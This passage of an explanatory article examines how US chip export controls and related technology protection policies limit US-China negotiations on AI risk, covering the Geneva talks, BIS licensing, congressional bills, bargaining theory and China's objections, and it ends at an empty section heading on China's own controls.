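# Technology protection policies as a limit on international AI safety negotiation

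## What are technology protection policies, and which AI talks do they limit?

Technology protection policies are the measures a government takes to keep a rival from obtaining sensitive technology. On 10 May 2024, four days before American and Chinese officials were to meet in Geneva for their governments' first talks on the dangers of AI, the United States said it would not negotiate over these measures there. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", a senior Biden administration official told reporters on a press call, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks*.

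The same official added that the talks would not promote "any form of technical collaboration or cooperating on frontier research", a remark that Martina and Hunnicutt also reported for Reuters in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Before the delegations met, the American side had therefore ruled out both loosening controls in return for Chinese promises about safety and having scientists from the two countries work together on the most advanced systems. The two governments could still exchange views on technical risks and tell each other their concerns, but no deliverable was planned.

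Excluding technology controls from AI risk talks means refusing to bargain over them there, but the other side can still raise them. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, reported for the Associated Press that the Chinese delegation in Geneva complained about American "restrictions and pressure".

### What the policies cover

Export controls are the largest part of technology protection policy. They require a licence, which the government may refuse, before listed goods, software or know-how go to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of them. The law defines "export" so broadly that an engineer in California who shows controlled design files to a colleague with Chinese citizenship and no green card has exported them to China. Lawyers call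 this a deemed export, and it matters for any meeting where American and Chinese experts talk about how AI systems work.

The United States restricts both inbound and outbound investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body, can review foreign purchases of American companies. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI firms and required investors to report others. Research security rules, which apply mostly to universities, require scientists who take federal grants to disclose foreign funding and foreign appointments.

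Limits on access to AI models are the newest and least settled part of technology protection policies. A trained model is a large file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. Most developers of the strongest American models keep the file and sell use of the model over the internet. A government can restrict either the file or the service. Martina and Hunnicutt reported that when the Geneva talks opened, the Biden administration was already planning safeguards to keep American proprietary models from China and Russia.

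### How an export control works

Suppose a data centre company in Malaysia orders a thousand Nvidia H200 chips from a distributor in California. The distributor first has to classify the chips by finding them on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. High-performance AI chips are listed under entry 3A090. Whether a chip falls under this entry depends mainly on its score, which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Under the thresholds that BIS set in 2023, the entry covers data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, along with some weaker chips that have a lot of computing power for their size. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

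Whether the distributor needs a licence depends on both the code and the destination. Advanced chips going to China have needed a licence since October 2022. The Commerce Department announced the same requirement for Malaysia only on 16 November 2026, along with Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would pass the chips on to China, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported.

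Controls also depend on the end user, the person or organisation that will use the chips. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence, and for many of them the requirement extends to ordinary goods that any other customer could buy without one. Exporters need to do more than check a customer's name against the list. In September 2026, Pao's *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* described how a report about the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had caused uncertainty before a presidential summit.

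The Malaysian company could also keep every chip in its own building and rent the computing power to a customer in Shanghai. For years this was a large gap in the controls, because they applied to the movement of hardware. The November 2026 rule addresses it by requiring data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before supplying large volumes of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China.

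If the Malaysian buyer later sells the servers to a firm in Shenzhen, that is a re-export and needs a licence from BIS, even though no American takes part. The United States claims similar authority over many chips made in Taiwan with American software and machinery. Enforcement is hardest in these cases because the seller, the buyer and the goods are all abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion to China.

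When BIS receives a licence application, it consults other departments, including Defense and State, and decides under a review policy for that kind of export. Under a "presumption of denial", officials expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they start without that expectation. The Trump administration moved the H200 and a comparable chip made by AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* reports. The same licence requirement can therefore stop nearly every sale to China or allow many, depending on instructions that a president can change without going to Congress. Because the controls can be changed this way, China has a reason to ask about them in negotiations, and the United States has a reason to declare that it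 will not answer.

### Why chips are the main object of control

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model, which is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, can take tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Developers also need data and good methods, but a licensing office can control chips more easily. Chips are physical goods with serial numbers and prices, and they have to be shipped, whereas data travels as files and methods spread through published papers and people who change jobs.

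The leading AI chips come from very few places. A small group of mostly American companies, with Nvidia far in front, designs them, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures most of them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced kind. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A government with influence over two or three of these companies can obstruct a supply that a rival would need many years to rebuild at home.

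BIS first used that position against China's AI industry as a whole on 7 October 2022. The new controls kept American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end chips for AI and supercomputing, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). BIS also required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and for the machines that equip advanced chip factories in China, and it barred American citizens and residents from helping such factories without permission. These controls on machinery and expertise were meant to slow China's efforts to make its own chips, which a control on chips alone would have encouraged.

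BIS justified the controls on military grounds, arguing that advanced computing would help China develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and speed up military planning. It added that the Chinese state used the technology for surveillance and other human rights abuses. Nextgov also attributes the several revisions made over the next eighteen months to fear of military use. The usual subjects of AI risk talks, which are accidents, loss of human control over AI and misuse by terrorists, were not part of the argument. The controls were already thirteen months old when the two presidents first agreed to discuss AI risk. American officials in Geneva were protecting a policy that other people had designed for a different problem, which helps explain why they saw no need to put it on the agenda.

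### AI risk talks and trade talks

AI risk talks are talks between governments on the dangers of AI. Trade talks cover what two economies sell each other and on what terms, and each side expects to give something up. When American and Chinese negotiators met in Paris before the presidents' summit of May 2026, the agenda included American tariffs, Chinese purchases of soybeans and Boeing aircraft, a proposed board to oversee investment, and China's export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and jet engines, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S.–China Trade Talks in Paris*. Export controls can evidently be a normal thing to negotiate. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that a permanent Board of Trade now exists for such matters and held its first meeting by video on 13 November 2026.

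In 2024 the two kinds of talks involved different people as well as different subjects. A White House technology official and a State Department envoy led the American delegation to Geneva. Watson's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), issued afterwards, lists Chinese officials from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls through BIS, also sent officials, but they were under instructions not to trade the controls away.

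By 2026, mostly the same officials handled trade and AI talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handle trade for their governments, met at a bank's headquarters in New York on 20 September to discuss trade, AI and critical minerals together, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) likewise placed the AI discussion within consultations on economic and trade issues. The two kinds of talks now differ only in subject. They are less separate than they were in Geneva, since the same negotiator may seek rare earths and discuss AI accidents on the same afternoon.

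The United States and China have held few meetings on AI risk. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that the risks of advanced AI needed attention, and the White House presented the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 as the follow-up. President Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new dialogue, which China announced first, without a date, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Bessent thought that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, Quartz (2026) reported, but officials were still planning them in July, and the exchange in New York took place in September. The presidents formalized the dialogue at the Washington summit a few days later. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the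 Chinese text uses "AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At that meeting, on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

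Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote computing. The United States was tightening its controls and talking to China about AI risk in the same week, as the sentence from May 2024 would lead one to expect. Why a government would insist on this arrangement is less obvious than it seems, because even someone who thinks the controls are a mistake can think these talks are the wrong place to undo them. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026), MacCarthy calls export controls "a policy of the past" that only hastens China's move to its own chips. Yet in July, MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) had already advised both governments to keep the controls out of AI risk talks.

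The exclusion may protect a military advantage and keep the talks from a dispute that would end them. But it also removes the concession that China has most often sought, and the secrecy that protects the technology may limit what experts can tell each other and what inspectors can check.

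## Why do governments say that these policies are not negotiable?

American officials were refusing to bargain over the controls well before the Geneva talks, and they have given several reasons. Some, if they are right, mean that the United States should never trade a control for anything, while others mean only that AI risk talks are a bad place to do it. The sentence from May 2024 is too short to distinguish the two kinds of reason, and officials seldom explain which they mean.

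### Security is not for sale

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, ran the department that issues chip licences. Chinese leaders had asked the United States to loosen export controls on technology with possible military uses and to withdraw Biden's order limiting American investment in Chinese firms that might do military work. In Beijing on 29 August 2023, Raimondo told reporters that she had "of course" said no, adding that "we don't negotiate on matters of national security" (McDonald 2023, *Gina Raimondo's double message to China*).

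Raimondo's statement is not literally true, because the United States often negotiates on national security, including with its enemies. In 1972 it agreed to freeze its number of long-range missile launchers in exchange for a Soviet freeze. She probably meant only that the United States will not accept a military risk in return for a commercial or diplomatic favour. That is a sensible rule, and it explains why an American negotiator would refuse to let Nvidia sell more chips in return for larger soybean orders.

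Raimondo's rule is a reason to keep the controls out of trade talks, but it does not justify keeping them out of AI risk talks. A Chinese promise to stop AI models from helping terrorists build a biological weapon would itself be a matter of national security. Trading a control for that promise might still be a bad bargain, but officials would have to work that out case by case. Yet the United States has been more willing to negotiate over the controls in trade talks than in AI risk talks. In November 2025, for example, it suspended one of them as part of a trade truce.

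Raimondo's refusal was also narrower than the quotation suggests. The day before it, the two governments had agreed to exchange information about American export controls, which she hoped would "increase compliance". They had also agreed to form a group on commercial disputes, which she thought gave them "a shot at reducing miscalculation". Neither step obliged the United States to change a rule. On the day of the refusal, the two sides also discussed working together on AI "guardrails and safety". American officials could therefore explain the controls, listen to complaints about them and talk about AI safety on the same visit, as long as they did not offer to change the controls in return for something.

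### The largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a different reason in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October 2022 chip controls. The United States had long followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he set a new aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

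When a government wants the largest possible lead in a technology, its negotiators have nothing they can easily give away. If the United States wants to stay two chip generations ahead of China, it can sell China a chip that is three generations old without weakening its policy, and ask for something in return. If it wants the largest possible lead, even that sale works against its policy, because every sale narrows the gap a little.

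Governments care about more than the size of their lead, though, so a concession that has drawbacks can still be worth making. Sullivan described a further use for the controls. He said the restrictions that the United States and its allies had put on Russia that year showed that controls could be a "strategic asset" for penalising adversaries. A government that penalises a rival to change its behaviour has to be willing to lift the penalty when the behaviour changes, so controls with that purpose are suited to negotiation. Sullivan also had in mind controls that simply weaken a rival's army, which are not.

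Sullivan has since defended the controls against the charge that they push China to make its own chips. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) argues that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a national priority before the United States considered the controls, and that relaxing them would give up "one of the most decisive advantages" that the United States and its allies have. MacCarthy thinks that the controls do speed up China's chipmaking, but argues that Chinese officials do not want to depend on American chips at all, because the United States could cut off the supply at any time. If MacCarthy is right, the United States would lose less by loosening the controls than Sullivan fears. China would also gain less, so American negotiators could not expect much in return.

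Present American policy is closer to the old sliding scale than to Sullivan's aim. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the Trump administration considers sales of the H200 to China case by case but does not allow sales of Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer. Yet this administration has also kept the controls out of its AI risk talks, so it must have a reason other than Sullivan's aim.

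### What the law requires

American law supports the refusal less than one might expect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the statute behind most of BIS's controls. Under its opening statement of policy, the United States should use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy. It should also use them only as far as necessary to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security, to significantly further American foreign policy, or to fulfil international obligations. The purposes that Congress listed include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction and preserving America's "qualitative military superiority".

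The Act directs the president to control exports to carry out this policy. But the policy statement does not specify any chip, performance threshold or country, and under the Act, courts cannot review most licensing decisions. Foreign policy is one of the permitted grounds for a control, so a president could loosen a control in exchange for a Chinese commitment on AI and argue that the bargain served American foreign policy. The closest thing in the Act to a ban on selling licences is a clause that forbids officials to charge exporters a fee for considering an application, which does not prevent the United States from accepting something in return from a foreign government.

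Officials also rely on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the core treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The treaty forbids most bans and licensing limits on exports and requires members to treat one another equally. A rule that stops Nvidia from selling to China but not to France appears to break both obligations. But Article XXI allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or other international emergency.

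China challenged the chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization had no authority to review questions of national security. WTO panels have not accepted this argument in other cases. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 another rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. These rulings have had little practical effect on the United States, which has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body and can leave a case without a final decision by appealing it.

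Article XXI allows a government to keep its controls but does not require it to. But it gives American lawyers a reason to dislike bargaining, because offering to relax a control in return for lower tariffs makes the control look like an ordinary trade measure. Relaxing a control in return for a promise about AI risk would worry them less, since that would at least look like security policy.

### What Congress would take out of the president's hands

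Congress may soon impose the obligation that the 2018 Act lacks. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it that week. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

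The AI Overwatch Act matters most for negotiation. Its sponsors want Congress to review sales of advanced chips to rivals as it has reviewed arms sales since 1976, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send each licence application to two committees at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.

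Congress can block an arms sale by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped a sale this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them.

The certification requirements in the original bill would have restricted a president more. Officials would have had to certify, among other things, that a sale would not harm America's advantage over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. If the United States had ten units of computing power and China had two, selling China one more would reduce the American advantage from fivefold to about threefold. An official who took the requirement literally could hardly approve a large sale.

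The bill also contains an outright ban, whose terms have changed as the bill moved through Congress. The original version would have stopped all licences for advanced chips until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on the subject, so the administration could have ended the ban itself by sending one. Bloomberg's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a House committee approved a version that banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years. The ban in the December text lasts 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. During that time the president could not offer China Blackwell chips in negotiations, but could still offer licences for other advanced chips, subject to the 30-day review, or promise to allow Blackwell sales once the ban ended.

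The other two bills affect bargaining less directly. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced chips. That would make it harder for an administration to quietly make concessions to China by enforcing the rules loosely. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would give allies 150 days to bring their controls into line with America's, Faisal reports, and companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

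A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House on its own. It would give the Commerce Department more authority over Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres, so by itself it would give the president more options. The defence bill would instead order the department to require a licence for such access. The department's November 2026 rule already covers much of this access, but a president can withdraw that rule, unlike a statute.

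The administration has not asked for these measures. Treasury Secretary Bessent said after returning from the Shenzhen summit that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A year earlier, the White House supported Nvidia's successful lobbying to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. This time the measures gained support after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, whom American officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China has denied the accusation. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors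 needed to include them in the defence bill.

### The allies' controls

The American controls would achieve much less if China could buy Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines freely. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands extended its own licence requirement to some of ASML's older lithography machines that September. Both governments acted after long pressure from the United States, knowing that their own companies would lose sales. ASML still expects to earn about a fifth of its 2026 revenue in China.

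Dutch and Japanese ministers can defend that sacrifice at home if the controls protect their countries' security too. This would be much harder if an American president traded the American controls for a deal that benefited mainly American farmers, or even for a promise about AI that the Netherlands and Japan had no part in drafting. Sullivan said in 2022 that controls work when they are "robust, durable, and comprehensive", and other governments have little reason to make sacrifices for a policy they expect the United States to drop.

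This reason has two weaknesses. First, it rules out trading the controls without consulting the allies, but American officials could consult them and loosen the controls jointly. Second, American pressure also helps keep the allies' controls in place, alongside their confidence in the United States. The United States claims authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, and the MATCH Act would use that authority against allies who did not follow. A government under such a threat can restrict its exports even if it doubts American commitment, although it may enforce the rules less enthusiastically.

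### Tied hands

Officials may also refuse to negotiate over a policy because refusing can get them better terms. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of a house worth $16,000 to its owner and $20,000 to a buyer. Any price in between would suit them both. Suppose that, before they agree on a price, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else and will lose $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than not buying. Once the owner has seen proof of the bet, the owner can only accept $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer gains by giving up the ability to pay more.

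This works only if the other side sees the commitment and believes it is hard to undo. When an unnamed official tells reporters that a policy is "not up for negotiation", everyone can see the commitment, but a later official can drop it with some embarrassment. A statute is much closer to Schelling's bet. Schelling noted that American negotiators could hold a position more firmly when legislation limited what they could concede. The 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would therefore strengthen Bessent's refusal, although he did not want the ban.

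Making a concession impossible can also backfire. The buyer's bet succeeds because the owner would still rather sell for $16,000 than not sell. If an agreement on AI risk is worth little to China without looser controls, Chinese negotiators will leave without one. The government also can't offer the concession later, when it might want something enough to trade for it.

The political scientist Robert Putnam connected this kind of bargaining to domestic politics in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. He described a negotiator as playing two games at once, one against the foreign government and one against the people at home who have to accept the result. He called the set of agreements those people would accept a "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set helps a negotiator insist on good terms, because the negotiator can truthfully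 say that the legislature would reject worse ones. It also makes it more likely that the two sides will fail to agree, or that one of them will sign a deal and then be unable to carry it out.

Few agreements on chips could win domestic approval in the United States. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 to press Trump on export controls. The Chinese government also watches Congress closely. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July it denounced the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill. The original AI Overwatch Act would even have cancelled licences that BIS had already granted. Chinese negotiators therefore have good reason to doubt that an American promise to loosen the controls would last. Congress can thus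 reduce what China would offer for a concession without passing anything, by making the concession look unlikely to last.

### Why AI risk talks are a bad place to trade them

Someone could reject nearly all of the arguments for never trading away the controls and still have practical reasons to keep the controls out of AI risk talks. Those reasons depend on circumstances that could change.

One reason governments say these policies are not negotiable is that chips are hard to trade fairly for promises. A Chinese company that receives a shipment of chips can use them for years, and the United States cannot take them back. A promise to test AI models more carefully may be hard to check, and the government that made it can abandon it at any time. The US Bureau of Industry and Security could reduce this problem by issuing licences in small batches, but officials would still need a way to check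 whether China was keeping its promise.

Another argument is that an American offer of chips would give Chinese officials a reason to hold back cooperation on safety that they might otherwise have given for nothing. If both countries would suffer from an AI accident, both gain from preventing one, and neither should need an inducement. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China before the September talks. The argument is weaker if China is less worried about the risks than the United States is, because China may then want compensation for precautions that it would not have taken on its own.

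Linking the two subjects would also make the AI talks vulnerable to every dispute over chips. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If the AI talks had depended on the chip controls, November's rule on remote computing could have ended them in the same way. Keeping the subjects apart has at least let the Americans make proposals while the chip dispute continues. In New York in September, Bessent suggested a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents, which did not include chip controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

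Bargaining over the controls would also slow the talks. Bessent now handles both trade and AI, but a lasting offer to change the controls needs the support of the Commerce Department, Congress and US allies. A group trying to agree on how to report an AI accident can work without waiting for that support.

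## What does China ask for, and what technology does it protect itself?

China has kept asking for looser chip controls, the one concession that American officials have ruled out. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) listed them among Xi's "top asks" at the Washington summit of September 2026. He did not get them there. The two governments extended their trade truce by two months and left technology restrictions and rare-earth supplies for the next round of trade talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

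In public, Chinese officials usually make a general objection rather than a request. They call the controls part of an American effort to hold China back and warn that rich countries may use AI safety as an excuse to deny technology to everyone else.

### The controls as containment

In March 2023, five months after BIS restricted chip sales to China, Xi told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. American officials replied that the controls were narrow and aimed at military uses. But Sullivan had already said publicly that the United States wanted the largest possible lead in advanced chips, and such a lead would hold back Chinese hospitals and banks as well as the army.

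The United States tightened its chip controls again on 17 October 2023. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry urged it to drop them immediately, according to the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. On the same day, Xi launched the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), a set of principles that calls for risk-based testing, human control of AI and joint action against terrorists who misuse it. The same document also claims an equal right for all countries to develop AI and complains about the controls, opposing disruption of the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* notes that the Initiative's security language mirrors British and American proposals, while China also uses the Initiative to protect its own access to AI.

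Chinese officials took both messages to Geneva in May 2024. Their published account is mostly about AI risks, global governance and the role of the United Nations, with one sentence on American restrictions. In that sentence, the English version on the government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), uses the phrase "solemn position". Geopolitechs' translated list of Chinese participants does not include the Commerce Ministry, which runs China's own export controls.

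More recently, Chinese officials have argued that the controls themselves make AI less safe. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, then immediately urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in September 2026 that exclusive "small circles" in technology split technical standards and leave systems incompatible, which creates a serious hidden danger for global security. Fu has a point about standards, since two governments will find it harder to compare accidents if their industries test and describe AI systems differently. But they could agree on common tests even if the United States sold China no chips.

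### Safety as a pretext

BIS justified the original chip controls on military grounds, so the charge that safety is a pretext does not fit them. It fits some newer proposals better. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping the chip restrictions. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

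The Foreign Ministry was milder, accepting that AI is dangerous but rejecting a remedy that would have left China behind. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day Guo said that China takes the risks of AI seriously and pointed to a new version of its safety framework, which Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) describes as an updated classification of risks with recommended countermeasures.

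Pakistan has made the same argument at the United Nations. On 23 September its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". He warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace of AI while restrictions hold others back, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Roytburg read the speech as a thinly veiled attack on the American chip controls. Pakistan also has its own grievance, because BIS has put dozens of Pakistani firms on the Entity List over nuclear and missile work.

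Pakistan is also a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched that summer. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them. No major Western democracy joined. Eight more governments, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

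The organisation's stated purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and keep its development beneficial, safe and fair. China presents it as a service to poorer countries, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Although China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, the new body is outside the UN system. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the launch and called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

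The organisation cannot make the United States license chip exports. But it gives China a group of governments that want access to AI more than they fear it. An American safety proposal will have trouble winning their support if it looks like a way to keep AI scarce.

### Talks as something to withdraw

China has often made cooperation on one subject depend on another, which negotiators call issue linkage. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained the reasoning to the American climate envoy John Kerry in September 2021. Wang said the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

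Eleven months later China acted on this view. On 5 August 2022, three days after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taiwan, the Foreign Ministry suspended climate talks with the United States, along with cooperation on drugs, crime and illegal migration. It also cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but the military talks did not resume for about another year.

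China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States on 17 July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had gone through only one round, in November 2023. Matthew Miller, the State Department spokesman, replied that China's approach undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely. China had also stopped the 2022 meetings on safety at sea just as its forces began large exercises around Taiwan, when an accident was more likely.

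Disputes over Taiwan caused both suspensions. Chip controls have not had the same effect. At Woodside, China agreed to talks on AI risk just a month after the United States tightened the controls in October 2023. China has usually responded to chip controls by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, for example, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after a new round of American chip measures.

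This record suggests that a large arms sale to Taiwan is more likely to interrupt the AI talks than another chip rule is. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged after the Geneva meeting that the two governments could not fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship. But suspending talks does not always prevent agreement. In November 2024, four months after China halted the nuclear talks, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

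### Why Chinese officials distrust arms control

An agreement to limit AI would resemble arms control, and China has long suspected that arms control protects whoever is ahead. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. China, which was a year away from its first bomb, called the treaty a fraud. The two superpowers had already carried out hundreds of tests and were asking other countries not to test.

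Chinese officials make a similar argument about warheads. RSIS cited estimates from January 2024 that China had about 500 and the United States had 3,708 in its stockpile. A freeze at those numbers or equal percentage cuts would preserve a sevenfold American advantage. China therefore says the United States and Russia should make deep cuts before it joins them.

In *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), the Tsinghua University scholar Li Bin explained China's attitude partly by its fear of falling behind in technology. Many Chinese people learn from their country's defeats in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that countries that fall behind get attacked. According to Li, this makes Chinese strategists worry more about missing an important technology than about having fewer weapons. Someone who thinks this way will see a policy that keeps China a generation behind in chips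 as a danger, whatever reason the United States gives for it.

Wu Riqiang, then at Renmin University, argued in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that China had reason to distrust inspections because they would weaken its nuclear deterrent. China had a small nuclear force and could not be sure that much of it would survive a surprise attack. It relied on the attacker being unsure too, because even one surviving missile could destroy a city. Inspectors who counted and located the missiles would reduce the attacker's uncertainty. The much larger American force, by contrast, could survive even if China knew its size.

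American critics reply that secrecy also hides a build-up. Estimates cited by RSIS show China's arsenal growing from 350 warheads in 2021 to 500 by January 2024, so its small size is becoming a weaker reason for staying out. Critics also doubt that China will use the channels it agrees to. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung endlessly in empty rooms. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, argued in June 2023 that foreign warships and aircraft could best prevent accidents by staying away from China. If the United States wants crisis channels partly so that its patrols can continue safely, China has a reason to make those channels less reliable. It has less reason to do so with a channel for warnings about AI accidents, which could affect both countries wherever they began.

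China's objection to freezes applies to AI only in some cases. Suppose the United States has ten units of computing power and China has two. A freeze would keep China at two, but a common ceiling of ten would let it catch up. The chip controls remove much of this benefit, because China cannot easily buy the other eight units and would have to make them itself. Chinese officials therefore have a reason to ask about chips when an American proposes a limit, even if the limit treats both countries equally.

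### China's own controls

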